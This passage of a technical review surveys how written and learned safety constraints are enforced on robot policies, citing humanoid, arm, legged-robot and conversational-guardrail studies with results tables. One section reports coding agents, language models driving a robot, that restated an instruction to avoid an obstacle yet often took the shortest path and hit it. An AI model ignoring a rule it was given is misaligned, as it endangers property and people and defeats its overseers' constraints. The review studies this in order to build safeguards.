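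The limit itself may also change. *AnySafe* (2025) describes three learned filters, each trained to detect a different forbidden region. None of them detected a new forbidden region that lay between two of the old ones. A more flexible filter did, once it was given an image of the new region. Supplying that image is the learned equivalent of an expert changing *d* in the wall formula.

Policies that learn safety only from safe demonstrations, with no separate limit, are less reliable still. In *ActSafeGuard* (2026), two large robot policies learned from demonstrations whose most extreme positions defined the safety limits. In familiar scenes, one policy stayed within the limits in 51 per cent of steps and the other in 23 per cent, though even a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), learned policies completed fewer tasks safely when researchers changed only what the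 robot observed, not the written safety requirement.

### Unfamiliar postures and movements

The easiest way to test the extrapolation argument is to start a robot from a new posture. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) did this with a real seven-joint arm in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*. They took a publicly available policy that had learned to reach for targets without safety constraints and put a single layer of hard constraints above it. This safety filter, a quadratic program, keeps the joints' positions, speeds and torques within the manufacturer's limits and prevents the arm from hitting itself.

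The policy specifies each joint's position as a displacement from a reference posture. The researchers replaced the reference posture used in training with the manufacturer's default, so the same displacements moved the joints to different positions. Without the constraint layer, one joint exceeded its limit and the arm shut itself down. With the layer, the joint stayed within its limit and the arm kept running. In familiar conditions, the layer had no measurable effect on the gripper's path.

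The same researchers then tested the Unitree H1, a humanoid whose walking policy had been trained with safety limits. During training, the algorithm could end an attempt when the robot exceeded a limit on joint position or torque or knocked its ankles together, so the policy learned to avoid doing so. The constraint layer enforced the same limits, along with constraints on joint speed and other self-collisions. They tried two versions of the layer, one that stays as close as possible to the policy's torques and one that stays close to the accelerations those torques would cause. Each version ran for about a minute on the real robot.

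| Limit | Policy alone | Layer, closest torques | Layer, closest accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 violations per second | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The policy had trained with torque limits, but it still broke them about nine times a second on the real robot and about three times a second in simulation. The layer prevented these violations in both settings. Neither version of the layer allowed any joint-speed violations in simulation, but the layer was much less successful at preventing them on the real robot, where one version made them worse.

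A stress test in simulation shows that this protection can be narrow. The researchers commanded high walking speeds from a policy trained with smaller safety margins between the ankles. In 200 trials, the robot always exceeded a joint limit or hit itself under the policy alone, after a median of 2.59 seconds. The constraint layer prevented all of these violations, but the robot still fell in every trial, after a median of about three seconds. When the researchers ignored the violations and let the policy continue alone, the robot stayed upright about as long. The layer did not make the robot steadier, and none of its limits covered falling.

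Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026), in *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, tested constraints on another humanoid, the Unitree G1. Their framework, ConstrainedMimic, adds constraints to policies that have already learned to copy human movements. One filter corrects the reference motion before the policy receives it, and another corrects the torques the policy produces. Each filter ranks a single layer of soft barrier conditions above its other goals.

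When a person crossed their arms in front of their body, a robot copied the movement and hit itself. Developers know a robot's shape before training and often penalise self-collision in the reward. Even so, a robot running TWIST2, a widely capable policy, was colliding with itself in 37.6 per cent of frames across 100 simulated trials. Correcting the reference reduced this to 8.5 per cent, correcting the torques to 0.35 per cent, and doing both to 0.02 per cent.

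### Limits that change after training

An expert may also want to tighten a limit after the policy is trained. *Learning Reactive Dexterous Grasping via Hierarchical Task-Space RL Planning* describes an MIT system that lets them do this. A seven-joint arm carries a hand with 20 joints. One policy commands the palm's velocity and another the fingertips' velocities, each 100 times a second. A quadratic program converts these commands into joint speeds 500 times a second while enforcing distance margins, joint ranges and speed limits.

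The policies were trained through this layer, with a softened version of the constraints that could be computed for thousands of simulated robots at once. In simulation, they grasped and lifted objects in 81.4 per cent of attempts with the five-fingered hand. A single network that controlled the joints directly and learned the limits from penalties succeeded in only 13.2 per cent. It kept hitting joint limits and obstacles early in training, which cut its attempts short. A single policy above the constraint layer did almost as well as the two policies, at 80.9 per cent, so most of the gain came from the layer, which also took over coordinating the joints.

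After training, the researchers lowered the arm's joint speed limit from 2 rad/s to 1 rad/s. The robot took longer but grasped about as reliably, with no retraining. The design would also let an operator widen the distance margins, but this experiment changed only the speed limits.

Tightening a limit far enough makes the task impossible. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) restricted the hip joints of a six-legged robot to ranges of 40, 25 and 15 degrees after training. The hips stayed within each range, whereas without a limit they hit their mechanical stops. With a smaller range, the legs had to swing more often to maintain the same speed. If the range were too small, they would have to swing faster than the joints can move.

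### New obstacles

A formula protects against a new obstacle only if the controller knows where the obstacle is. In a second test with the G1, Morton and colleagues added a table that the policies had never encountered. The reference motion was a karate chop that would take the hand through the tabletop. They varied the table's height and played the motion at between half and twice its normal speed. For each row of the results table, they ran 100 simulated trials with each of two policies.

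| Correction | TWIST2: frames in violation | TWIST2: average deepest violation | SONIC: frames in violation | SONIC: average deepest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 424 mm | 18.9% | 253 mm |
| Reference only | 12.6% | 100 mm | 7.6% | 65 mm |
| Torques only | 0.28% | 0.09 mm | 3.10% | 5.98 mm |
| Both | 0.05% | 0.02 mm | 0.29% | 0.25 mm |

Correcting the reference alone often failed because the policy tracked it poorly. The corrected motion kept the hand above the table, but the policy overshot that motion. The torque filter acts after the policy and can still slow the hand. However, someone had to give both filters the tabletop's position. Morton and colleagues acknowledge that they make strong assumptions about the position and shape of obstacles, and they have not yet connected the filters to the robot's own cameras.

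Even when the robot knows where an obstacle is, a predefined constraint may not keep it safe. When the G1 had to walk under a bar at head height, it could bend forwards or lean back. Both movements satisfied the distance constraint, but the robot could not keep its balance while leaning back. In another test, an obstacle moved towards the robot while it stood still. The filter treated the feet as fixed, so it could not avoid the collision. The researchers added a second barrier condition for the robot's position on the floor, which makes it step away. They describe this as safe in most cases, but not guaranteed.

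The MIT system also avoided an unfamiliar obstacle, a sphere in the path of its hand, but it used a repulsive field rather than its constraint layer. When the palm came within 10 cm of the sphere, the field added a velocity away from the sphere to the policy's command. The hand went round the sphere and completed the grasp. Roboticists used potential functions of this kind before quadratic programs. The field depended only on the palm's distance from the sphere, so it would not have kept the forearm away.

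A robot can add obstacles by itself if its sensors measure distance directly. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) turns each of 120 readings from a laser scanner on a four-legged robot into an obstacle with its own distance constraint. The paper's filter also checks these distances at 20 moments of a predicted stop, to make sure the robot can still brake in time. Each check covers 2,400 future distances, which the filter combines into one inequality.

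On two real maps, the robot succeeded in only 73.3 and 76.7 per cent of runs, even though the formula applied to every obstacle that the scanner detected. In simulated maps that differed strongly from those used in training, the success rate was 61.4 per cent. It dropped to 6.2 per cent when the researchers trained the policy with a crude approximation of how the filter changes its commands. The approximation leaves out a correction like the matrix M in the fourth section. The written rules were the same for both training methods, so a robot's success in a new setting also depends heavily on how its policy learned to work with them.

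### Pushes, slippery floors and rough ground

Of these systems, only the six-legged robot in Wang and colleagues' study has several strict ranks. It uses a hierarchical quadratic program with four priority levels.

| Priority | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The laws of motion, torque limits and joint limits |
| 2 | The joint motion that the policy asks for |
| 3 | No slipping, and no contact forces that the ground cannot support |
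| 4 | A steady body, with little rolling, pitching or bouncing |

The rules against slipping are safety rules, but they rank below the learned motion. They can still have an effect because the robot can produce the same motion in more than one way. The program chooses 60 numbers in each cycle: 24 accelerations, 18 joint torques and 18 components of force at the six feet. The laws of motion fix 24 of these numbers, and the policy's command fixes another 18. That leaves 18 free, so the robot can change how its feet share the load without changing how its joints move. If the policy commands a motion that the feet can't support however they share the load, the robot slips.

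Wang and colleagues compared four controllers in a simulator with slightly different physics from the training simulator. Each controller made ten attempts on a slope and ten on stairs. The researchers counted foot slips of more than 4 cm, joint collisions, and torques above 20 Nm.

| Controller | Slips | Joint collisions | Excess torque | Climbed the stairs | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
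| Written rules only, no learning | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never | 1.8 m/s |
| Learned, unconstrained | 5 | 4 | 5 | Never | 2.2 m/s |
| Learned to adapt to conditions, unconstrained | 2 | 6 | 6 | Always | 2.4 m/s |
| Learned, with the four levels | 1 | 2 | 0 | Always | 2.3 m/s |

The constrained robot had three hazardous events, compared with 14 for each unconstrained one, and it was almost as fast. The only other controller that climbed the stairs had one more slip, four more joint collisions and six more cases of excess torque. Most of the improvement was therefore in the hazards that the top level covers. Each controller had only 20 trials, and the researchers trained each policy separately, so the constraints may not explain the whole difference.

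A test on the real robot isolated the effect of the constraints by using one policy with two lower-level controllers. The robot, with its feet wrapped in plastic, was told to move at 1 m/s over foam padding covered with oiled plastic film. With the four-level program, it reached that speed in 0.3 seconds, and no joint collided or exceeded its torque limit. With an ordinary controller that pulls each joint towards its target like a damped spring, it took a second and never quite settled at the right speed. After about eight seconds it slipped badly, which led to a joint collision and excessive torque. The demonstration is convincing, but it covers only one type of floor and one speed.

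The MIT system also recovered from pushes. Someone pushed the arm away as it approached a spray bottle, and in another test knocked a soft toy out of the hand. Both times the robot tried again and succeeded. The recoveries came mostly from the policies, which observed the new positions and commanded a new approach. The constraint layer kept the corrected motion within the joint limits.

Rough ground can make the constraints conflict. Muraccioli and colleagues simulated their humanoid on a floor of tilted boxes that its policy had not met in training. With the policy alone, 79 per cent of trials ended because the robot violated a joint limit. The constraint layer reduced these violations, but more trials ended in falls instead. The quadratic program found no command that satisfied all the limits in about 5 per cent of cases for one version of the layer and 11 per cent for the other. The controller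 then either damped the joints' motion or passed on the policy's command with its torques capped, and neither choice carries a guarantee. The researchers suggest ranking the constraints on joint position and collision above those on torque and speed in future.

### Correct formulas with wrong numbers

The slippery floor also shows that a correct formula can fail when one of its values is wrong. A floor can support a sideways force of roughly the friction coefficient times the load on the foot. The six-legged robot weighs about 30 kg, so when it stands on three feet, each carries about 100 N. If the controller assumes a coefficient of 0.5, it allows 50 N of sideways force per foot. On a floor with a coefficient of 0.1, a foot starts to slide at 10 N, and the controller detects no violation.

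Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the assumed friction coefficient by fixing it at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on an oiled film. The lower the value, the less the feet slipped and the further the robot moved with each step. Normally, a network trained in simulation estimates the coefficient as the robot walks. The predefined formula therefore depends on a learned estimate for its key input, and on an unfamiliar floor the network has to extrapolate.

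Errors in the robot's own model have a similar effect. Muraccioli and colleagues found that the official model of their humanoid differed from the real robot's mass by more than 8 kg, over 10 per cent of its weight. They corrected the model by hand and added an observer, a program that estimates unexplained forces from the robot's motion. The remaining errors probably account for the violations of the joint speed limits. Suppose such an error changes a joint's acceleration by up to δ, and the constraint corrects violations at a rate λ. A joint that starts within its limit can then exceed it by at most

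δ/λ for speed, and 4δ/λ² for position,

if the constraint brings the joint to its position limit as quickly as it can without overshooting. With δ = 5 rad/s² and λ = 50 per second, the excess is 0.1 rad/s in speed and 0.008 rad, or about half a degree, in position. This explains how position limits can hold while speed limits fail. A larger λ reduces both errors but needs a faster controller, and communication delays began when the researchers ran this humanoid above 400 cycles a second.

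The G1 had the same problem. In simulation, the torque filter almost always kept its hand above the table. On the real robot, the hand went slightly past the limit during fast movements because of delays, noise, friction and inaccurate values for the robot's mass. Combining the two filters gave better protection. Using the torque filter also requires knowing which feet are on the ground, and Morton and colleagues tested it only with both feet planted.

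Some controllers estimate an unknown force and adjust their barrier condition to it, but this can fail if the force changes. In *Neural Barriers* (2026), one such controller kept the robot in its safe set under simulated forces that attracted or repelled the robot. When the force varied over time, the barrier function fell as low as −0.42, and a negative value means the robot has left the safe set. A more cautious type of controller kept the robot safe throughout, but much further from the obstacle.

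Finally, the robot may fail to notice that a rule applies. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* tested the model that selects written rules from the robot's library, using 93 rules and 150 new combinations of task and scene. The model selected rules more accurately than a search by similarity of meaning but still missed many that applied, so written rules are only as reliable in new situations as the model that selects them.

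### A coding agent that ignored a written rule

A written rule has little effect if the robot only reads it. *SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, which are language models that control a robot by writing and running programs. The agent was instructed to move something without touching a nearby obstacle, such as a wine bottle. It recognised the obstacle and even restated the rule, but often took the shortest path and hit the obstacle anyway.

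SafeHarness builds the rule into the tools the agent uses to act. An image model draws boxes around the target and the obstacle, and the agent proposes a route. A separate program rejects any route that would bring the gripper, or an object it holds, within 12 cm of the obstacle's sides or 5 cm of its top, and the agent must then plan again. The robot also stops and replans if it gets stuck or comes closer to the obstacle than expected. To grasp or release something beside an obstacle, it approaches from the side away from the obstacle.

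The researchers ran 320 simulated attempts with each version of the agent, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An attempt counted as a collision if the obstacle moved by more than 1 mm.

| Version of the agent | Task completed | Obstacle not moved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 34.4% | 62.5% | 30.9% |
| With stored skills and a learned policy | 50.0% | 34.4% | 18.8% |
| With SafeHarness as well | 81.2% | 91.9% | 78.1% |

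Stored skills made the agent more capable but less safe, because it had learned them in scenes without obstacles and repeated them without adapting them to the rule. The harness improved both capability and safety. In 40 trials on a real arm with the older GPT-5.5, it raised task completion from 27.5 to 65 per cent and collision avoidance from 45 to 82.5 per cent.

This case is related to ranking but isn't an example of it, because Xu and colleagues treat safety as equal to the task. Their program also checks whole routes instead of every motor command, and it depends on the image model to locate the obstacle. But the 12 cm limit is a predefined constraint, and it worked in scenes that the agent's skills did not cover.

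Their comparison also includes AEGIS, an earlier system that puts a single barrier layer above a learned policy. The layer raised collision avoidance from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent and usually helped the robot complete its task. But on longer tasks with two goals, completion fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent. Xu and colleagues explain that such a filter can block a dangerous motion but cannot provide a better route. Adding more demonstrations of safe behaviour seems to be a poor substitute for either method. In a separate benchmark they cite, ten times as many collision-free demonstrations reduced the collision rate by less than three percentage points.

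### Has anyone compared the two directly?

None of these experiments, and apparently no other published study, compares a written limit with one learned from data by making the same change for both on the same robot and counting the violations. The mazes in the previous section come close, because the robot planned with both true and learned maps and did better with the true ones, but the demonstrations came from the same mazes.

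The tests on the two humanoids varied how the limits took effect, but not where they came from. The H1's policy had trained with written limits on torque and joint position, and the constraint layer then enforced the same limits as the robot moved. The results are therefore good evidence for enforcing a limit at run time, but much weaker evidence for having a person write it. A learned limit might also have outperformed the policy alone if the constraint layer had enforced it.

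Learned filters have also worked in some unfamiliar scenes. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter that learned from camera images to prevent spills, a hazard that is hard to express as a distance. It reduced failures by 63.6 per cent compared with a policy that only imitated demonstrations, and it still worked when the researchers changed the background and the colour of a bag of sweets. These changes affect how a scene looks but hardly affect how a bag spills, so a new bag shape or a much heavier load would be a harder test.

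A direct comparison would be practical because some learned constraints have the same form as written ones. Researchers could run the same arm with the expert's inequality for the wall and then with one learned from demonstrations, keeping the policy and quadratic program the same. They could start the arm from new postures, push it, move the wall with and without updating the map, and make the camera less accurate. They would also have to count completed tasks because, as *MANIGUARD* warns, a robot can reduce its violations by doing less.

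## Which safety requirements cannot be written this way?

A ranked controller can enforce a requirement only if it can be written as an inequality on the robot's motion. Many safety requirements can't be, because they depend on what objects are for, the order of events, or how often something happens, or because they require the robot to do something rather than avoid it. Researchers have methods that partly handle each kind, but every method either weakens the guarantee or leaves part of the requirement to a learned policy.

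### What an inequality needs

The wall constraint works because the controller can calculate the gripper's distance from the wall in every cycle. The distance also has a usable Jacobian, so the controller can determine which joint motions increase it. The limit applies at each instant, so the controller doesn't need a record of past motion. Other requirements lack at least one of these properties.

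| Requirement | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Don't damage anything valuable | A quantity the robot can measure |
| Move the laptop away from the water | A usable Jacobian, until the gripper touches the laptop |
| Switch the grill off after cooking | A limit at each instant, because the duty depends on earlier events |
| Block the corridor for at most 5 per cent of the night | A limit at each instant, because no single moment breaks the rule |

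### A cup of water near a laptop

*Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) describes a robot that learns to place a cup of water on a table with electronic equipment on it. The reward depends only on where the cup ends up. A distance limit would stop the cup from hitting a laptop, but a robot holding the cup 30 cm above the keyboard could satisfy the limit and still ruin the laptop with a spill.

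In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote part of this requirement as ordinary constraints for a real seven-joint arm. They gave a language model the name of the object in the gripper and asked whether that object would be unsafe above, under or around each object in the scene. A cup of water, for example, is unsafe above a laptop. Their software then took the laptop's shape from a three-dimensional map, placed a copy overhead, beyond the robot's reach, and fitted a smooth surface around both. The gripper had to stay out of the resulting tall column above the laptop.

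For a round column with a radius of 20 cm, the barrier function is roughly

h = (r/0.2)² − 1,

where r is the gripper's horizontal distance from the centre in metres. At r = 0.3 m, h is 1.25 and changes by 15 per metre. In one demonstration, the researchers compared the normal condition ḣ ≥ −h² with a cautious one, ḣ ≥ −h²/4. In this example, the normal condition lets the gripper approach at about 10 cm/s and the cautious one at 2.6 cm/s. An instruction to be careful thus becomes a factor of four.

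People then steered the arm by remote control. With a filter that prevented only collisions and joint-limit violations, an arm carrying water near a laptop and books violated the new constraints 41.9 per cent of the time. With the full filter, there were no violations in 40 runs. However, these results count only violations of the constraints that the language model produced, and some of those constraints may have been wrong.

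The researchers tested the language model, GPT-4o, separately on more than 50 constraints. When they asked about one pair of objects at a time, it found 99 per cent of the necessary constraints, but only 60 per cent of those it proposed were necessary. When they asked for all the constraints at once, the figures fell to 78 and 29 per cent. They had adjusted the final prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data, so results could be worse in an unfamiliar kitchen. Unnecessary constraints can keep the arm out of space it needs, though they won't cause a spill.

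Tilting the cup also spills water. The researchers turned the tilt limit into a penalty because a hard limit would more often have left the program without a solution. The arm can therefore tilt the cup a little to follow its command more closely. A ranked controller could avoid this trade-off by giving the tilt limit its own priority level, below collision avoidance.

Bharadhwaj also points out that the robot might push the electronics aside before it moves the cup, but no prohibition requires this. Suppose an expert adds a requirement that the laptop be at least 50 cm from the cup's path, and ranks it just below collision avoidance. Until the gripper touches the laptop, no joint motion changes the laptop's position, so the Jacobian is zero and every command misses the requirement by the same amount. The controller records that amount as slack, freezes it, and passes every command on to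 the next level, so the robot carries the water as if the requirement did not exist. Without slack, the program would have no solution and the robot would need a fallback, such as stopping.

### Rules about the order of events

To clear the table first, the robot needs a way to represent the order of its actions. *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning* (Li, Serlin and colleagues, 2019) uses temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In this language, an expert could write "Do not carry the cup across the table until the laptop is on the shelf, and eventually deliver the cup."

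Software converts the formula into an automaton, a diagram of stages with conditions for moving from one to the next. Some stages are traps, from which the robot can no longer satisfy the formula. For the cup, the robot enters a trap if it crosses the table too early. A barrier function blocks commands that would lead into a trap, and a learned policy must get the robot through the other stages.

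The reward comes from the same diagram. Suppose the robot moves to the next stage when the laptop is more than 0.5 m away. At 0.3 m the reward is −0.2, and at 0.6 m it is +0.1, so the policy learns from partial progress. The current stage also records what the robot has already done, so the constraints can change during the task. If a robot must visit areas A, B and C in order without returning to any of them, B and C are forbidden at first. After it has visited A, the forbidden areas are A and C.

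Li, Serlin and colleagues tested the method on two robots, one that prepared hot dogs and one that served them. The cooking automaton had 22 stages and 43 transitions. The barrier functions kept both robots in their safe regions throughout training in simulation. The barrier functions also improved the final policies, because the robots had less to learn and violations didn't cut their attempts short. Policies trained only to imitate 200 demonstrations could not complete the cooking task.

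Automata can grow rapidly as formulas become more complex, which makes learning harder. The researchers assumed simple linear motion and planned only the gripper's path. Safety on a real arm therefore depends on how closely the gripper follows that path, and the elbow needs separate protection.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* also includes a test of ordering for filters that use camera images. A simulated arm has to stack three or four coloured blocks in a prescribed order, so it must satisfy several constraints in sequence.

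### Duties to act

In the hot dog experiment, the barrier functions enforced only prohibitions, so nothing guaranteed that the learned policy would complete the actions the recipe required. One of these was switching off the grill after applying ketchup, and the ketchup step took the longest and had the lowest success rate. A robot that got stuck at that step would leave the grill on without violating any prohibition.

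An expert can sometimes turn a duty into a prohibition, such as "do not apply ketchup until the grill is off". This guarantees the order of the two steps, but the robot could comply by never turning the grill off. The same approach is safer for the cup of water, which does no harm if the robot leaves it where it is.

Setting a deadline is a stronger method. Suppose the gripper is 1 m from the grill's switch and has 20 seconds to reach it. The expert can require that

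distance to the switch ≤ 0.05 × (seconds remaining).

The permitted distance shrinks by 5 cm every second, so the controller has a limit to enforce at each instant and no lower-ranked task can delay the gripper. The expert has to know that 20 seconds is enough and that the path is clear. They must also decide whether this duty ranks above or below keeping away from someone standing next to the grill. Pressing the switch would need a further requirement.

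### Limits on how often something happens

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) studied rules for how often video game characters must meet a condition. In their first test, a character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, staying off lava 99 per cent of the time, and having energy left 99 per cent of the time.

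The first attempt used penalties, with seven possible weights for each rule. With two rules, 2 of the 49 combinations produced a policy that followed the rules and performed well. With three rules, none of the 343 combinations did.

For each unwanted behaviour, their alternative records a 1 at every step where the behaviour occurs and a 0 at every other step. The average is then the share of steps with that behaviour, so the designer can write the limit for lava as 0.01, or 1% of steps. During training, the algorithm increases a rule's weight while the character exceeds the limit and reduces it once the character complies, so the designer doesn't have to guess the weights.

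When given five rules at once, the character learned to follow them all but failed at its task. The researchers solved this by adding a constraint that the character reach its goal in 99 per cent of attempts. This gives the task the same standing as the rules instead of ranking safety above it. That may be reasonable in a video game, but a delivery robot should not be allowed to injure someone to meet its delivery target.

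Like the cost budgets in the first section, Roy and colleagues' limits apply only on average, and only after training. A limit of one per cent of the time allows 36 seconds per hour, and those seconds can come all at once. A cap on the number of events is easier to enforce strictly. If a robot may enter an area five times, software can count the visits and forbid entry after the fifth, which turns the rule back into a limit at each instant.

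### Rules in ordinary language

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) let people state rules in plain English. They collected 984 rules for a simple grid world and 2,381 for a simulated robot. Some rules limited how many times the robot could enter a dangerous area, and others set a minimum distance. Still others applied only after a certain event, for example "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

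In the grid world, one network converts each rule and the robot's current view into a map of forbidden squares and a limit on the number of violations. A second network uses these to choose actions. Because the networks are separate, the researchers could teach the robot a new task without retraining the first network, and could combine several rules by adding their maps. The method earned up to 11 times as much reward as the alternatives and reduced violations by a factor of up to 1.8. The researchers still considered the benchmark far from solved, and the method is designed to limit violations on average rather than to prevent each one.

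Ordinary language lets more people write constraints, but it doesn't expand the range of constraints the robot can enforce. The system turns every sentence into a set of forbidden squares and a number, and the rules cover only what the robot should not do.

The form that Feng and colleagues use has a similar limitation. It has no field for sound, so a slow robot with a noisy fan would count as complying with "be quiet around the bed". A microphone could measure the noise, but the controller would still need a model of how each command affects the noise.

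### Rules that depend on the scene

People can't state every rule in advance, because some depend on what the robot finds when it arrives. For example, a row of traffic cones may close off an area even though a robot could fit between them. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system that infers such rules from camera images.

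CORE uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to look for hazards and describe safe and unsafe regions. Each description combines an object with "on", "near", "around" or "between". For example, the model might label the region "around" a wet-floor sign or "between" two cones as unsafe. Other software finds the region in the image and transfers it to a map of 20 cm squares. A square counts as safe if at least half of the observations of it were safe, and a barrier function keeps the robot out of the other squares.

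The researchers ran 60 simulated trials with each method. In half of them, the robot's original controller was leading it into a danger other than a collision.

| Source of the rules | Dangerous trials handled safely | Harmless trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 96.6% | 100% |
| CORE | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| Language model, before seeing the scene | 16.6% | 93.3% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 0% | 100% |

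On a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 trials. Obstacle avoidance alone did badly, partly because the researchers designed the dangerous trials to require more than avoiding obstacles. The third row is more informative because it shows how little general rules helped without being adapted to the scene.

All of CORE's failures, in simulation and on the real robot, happened because the system chose the wrong rule or put it in the wrong place, not because the barrier function failed to enforce a correct constraint. In a separate test on 100 images, the vision-language model described unsafe regions correctly 85 per cent of the time and safe ones 91 per cent of the time, averaging 4.1 seconds per image.

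Suppose a robot travelling at 0.5 m/s is 4 m from a hazard. It has eight seconds, enough for about two answers from the model. If the errors were independent, both answers would be wrong about 2 per cent of the time. But a sign that is hard to recognise in one image is likely to be hard in the next. Ravichandran and colleagues allow for this and guarantee that 90 per cent of journeys will be safe if their estimate of the detection rate is sound. In simulation, CORE failed twice because the model recognised the danger too late.

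CORE covers only rules about where the robot may go. AEGIS, the barrier layer that Xu and colleagues compared with SafeHarness, is narrower and addresses only collisions. *VLSA* (2025) explains that a vision-language model identifies objects that could obstruct a robot arm, and a barrier function then keeps the arm from hitting them. AEGIS can be added to an existing policy without retraining.

### Can layered robot safety work in conversation?

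A robot that talks to people can also cause harm through what it says. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) proposes applying layered robot safety to foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind most chatbots. One model generates a possible reply, and a separate observer checks it against written rules before the robot speaks.

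In one example, a reply to a frustrated person must score at least 0.50 for empathy. If the tolerance is 0.05, a reply that scores 0.21 falls 0.29 short, so the observer rejects it and asks for another. A reply that scores 0.47 is within the tolerance and passes. If the model keeps failing, the robot can use a prepared response.

Although this resembles a constraint with slack, the observer has no equivalent of a Jacobian, because nobody has a formula for how a sentence will affect someone's distress. It therefore can't calculate the closest acceptable reply. Instead, it reports which rule a reply broke and how, and the model uses this feedback to write another. The score is also an estimate, so the observer may misjudge the person's mood and approve a hurtful reply. The proposal borrows the independent check and fallback from robot safety, but not the mathematical guarantee. Ramnauth and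 colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no absolute guarantees, and they present their three applications as evidence that the approach is feasible, not that it outperforms the alternatives.

In two of those applications, the robot's duty depended on the situation. A robot that helped autistic adults practise small talk at home skipped a session if it detected several people in conversation. Another robot helped upset children calm down at school, and sometimes had to interrupt a child who was stuck on one subject. Staying silent was safe in the first case but could prolong the child's distress in the second. A fallback that always stops the robot would therefore be wrong for some duties, though it is often best for an arm near a wall.

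### Does safety need continuing human feedback?

Bharadhwaj argues that behaviour like moving the electronics first requires people to keep giving a robot feedback, because fixed constraints and objectives are not enough. In the proposed audit, people watch sections of the robot's behaviour and mark each one as acceptable or not. If they reject a section during training, they replace the reward function with another from a prepared set. The finished robot comes with a sheet that lists the share of acceptable sections for each task.

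The argument is convincing about missing rules. A controller can't detect that nobody thought to protect the laptop, but a person who watches the robot carry water over it will probably notice. Feedback is much less suitable as the only protection, because a person can't check hundreds of commands a second and may not react until the water has spilled. Bharadhwaj also concedes that people can't realistically supervise training for hours or days, and that they would need a reasonable set of replacement rewards. Another weakness is that a score of 0.87 on the audit sheet doesn't show whether the other 13 per cent were clumsy movements or broken laptops.

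Feedback works better when it changes the constraints and the controller enforces them. For example, Madan and colleagues' bed-bathing robot lowers a force threshold in response to a complaint about comfort. Similarly, a person who sees a robot carry water over a laptop could add a constraint against this, and would not have to watch for that mistake again.
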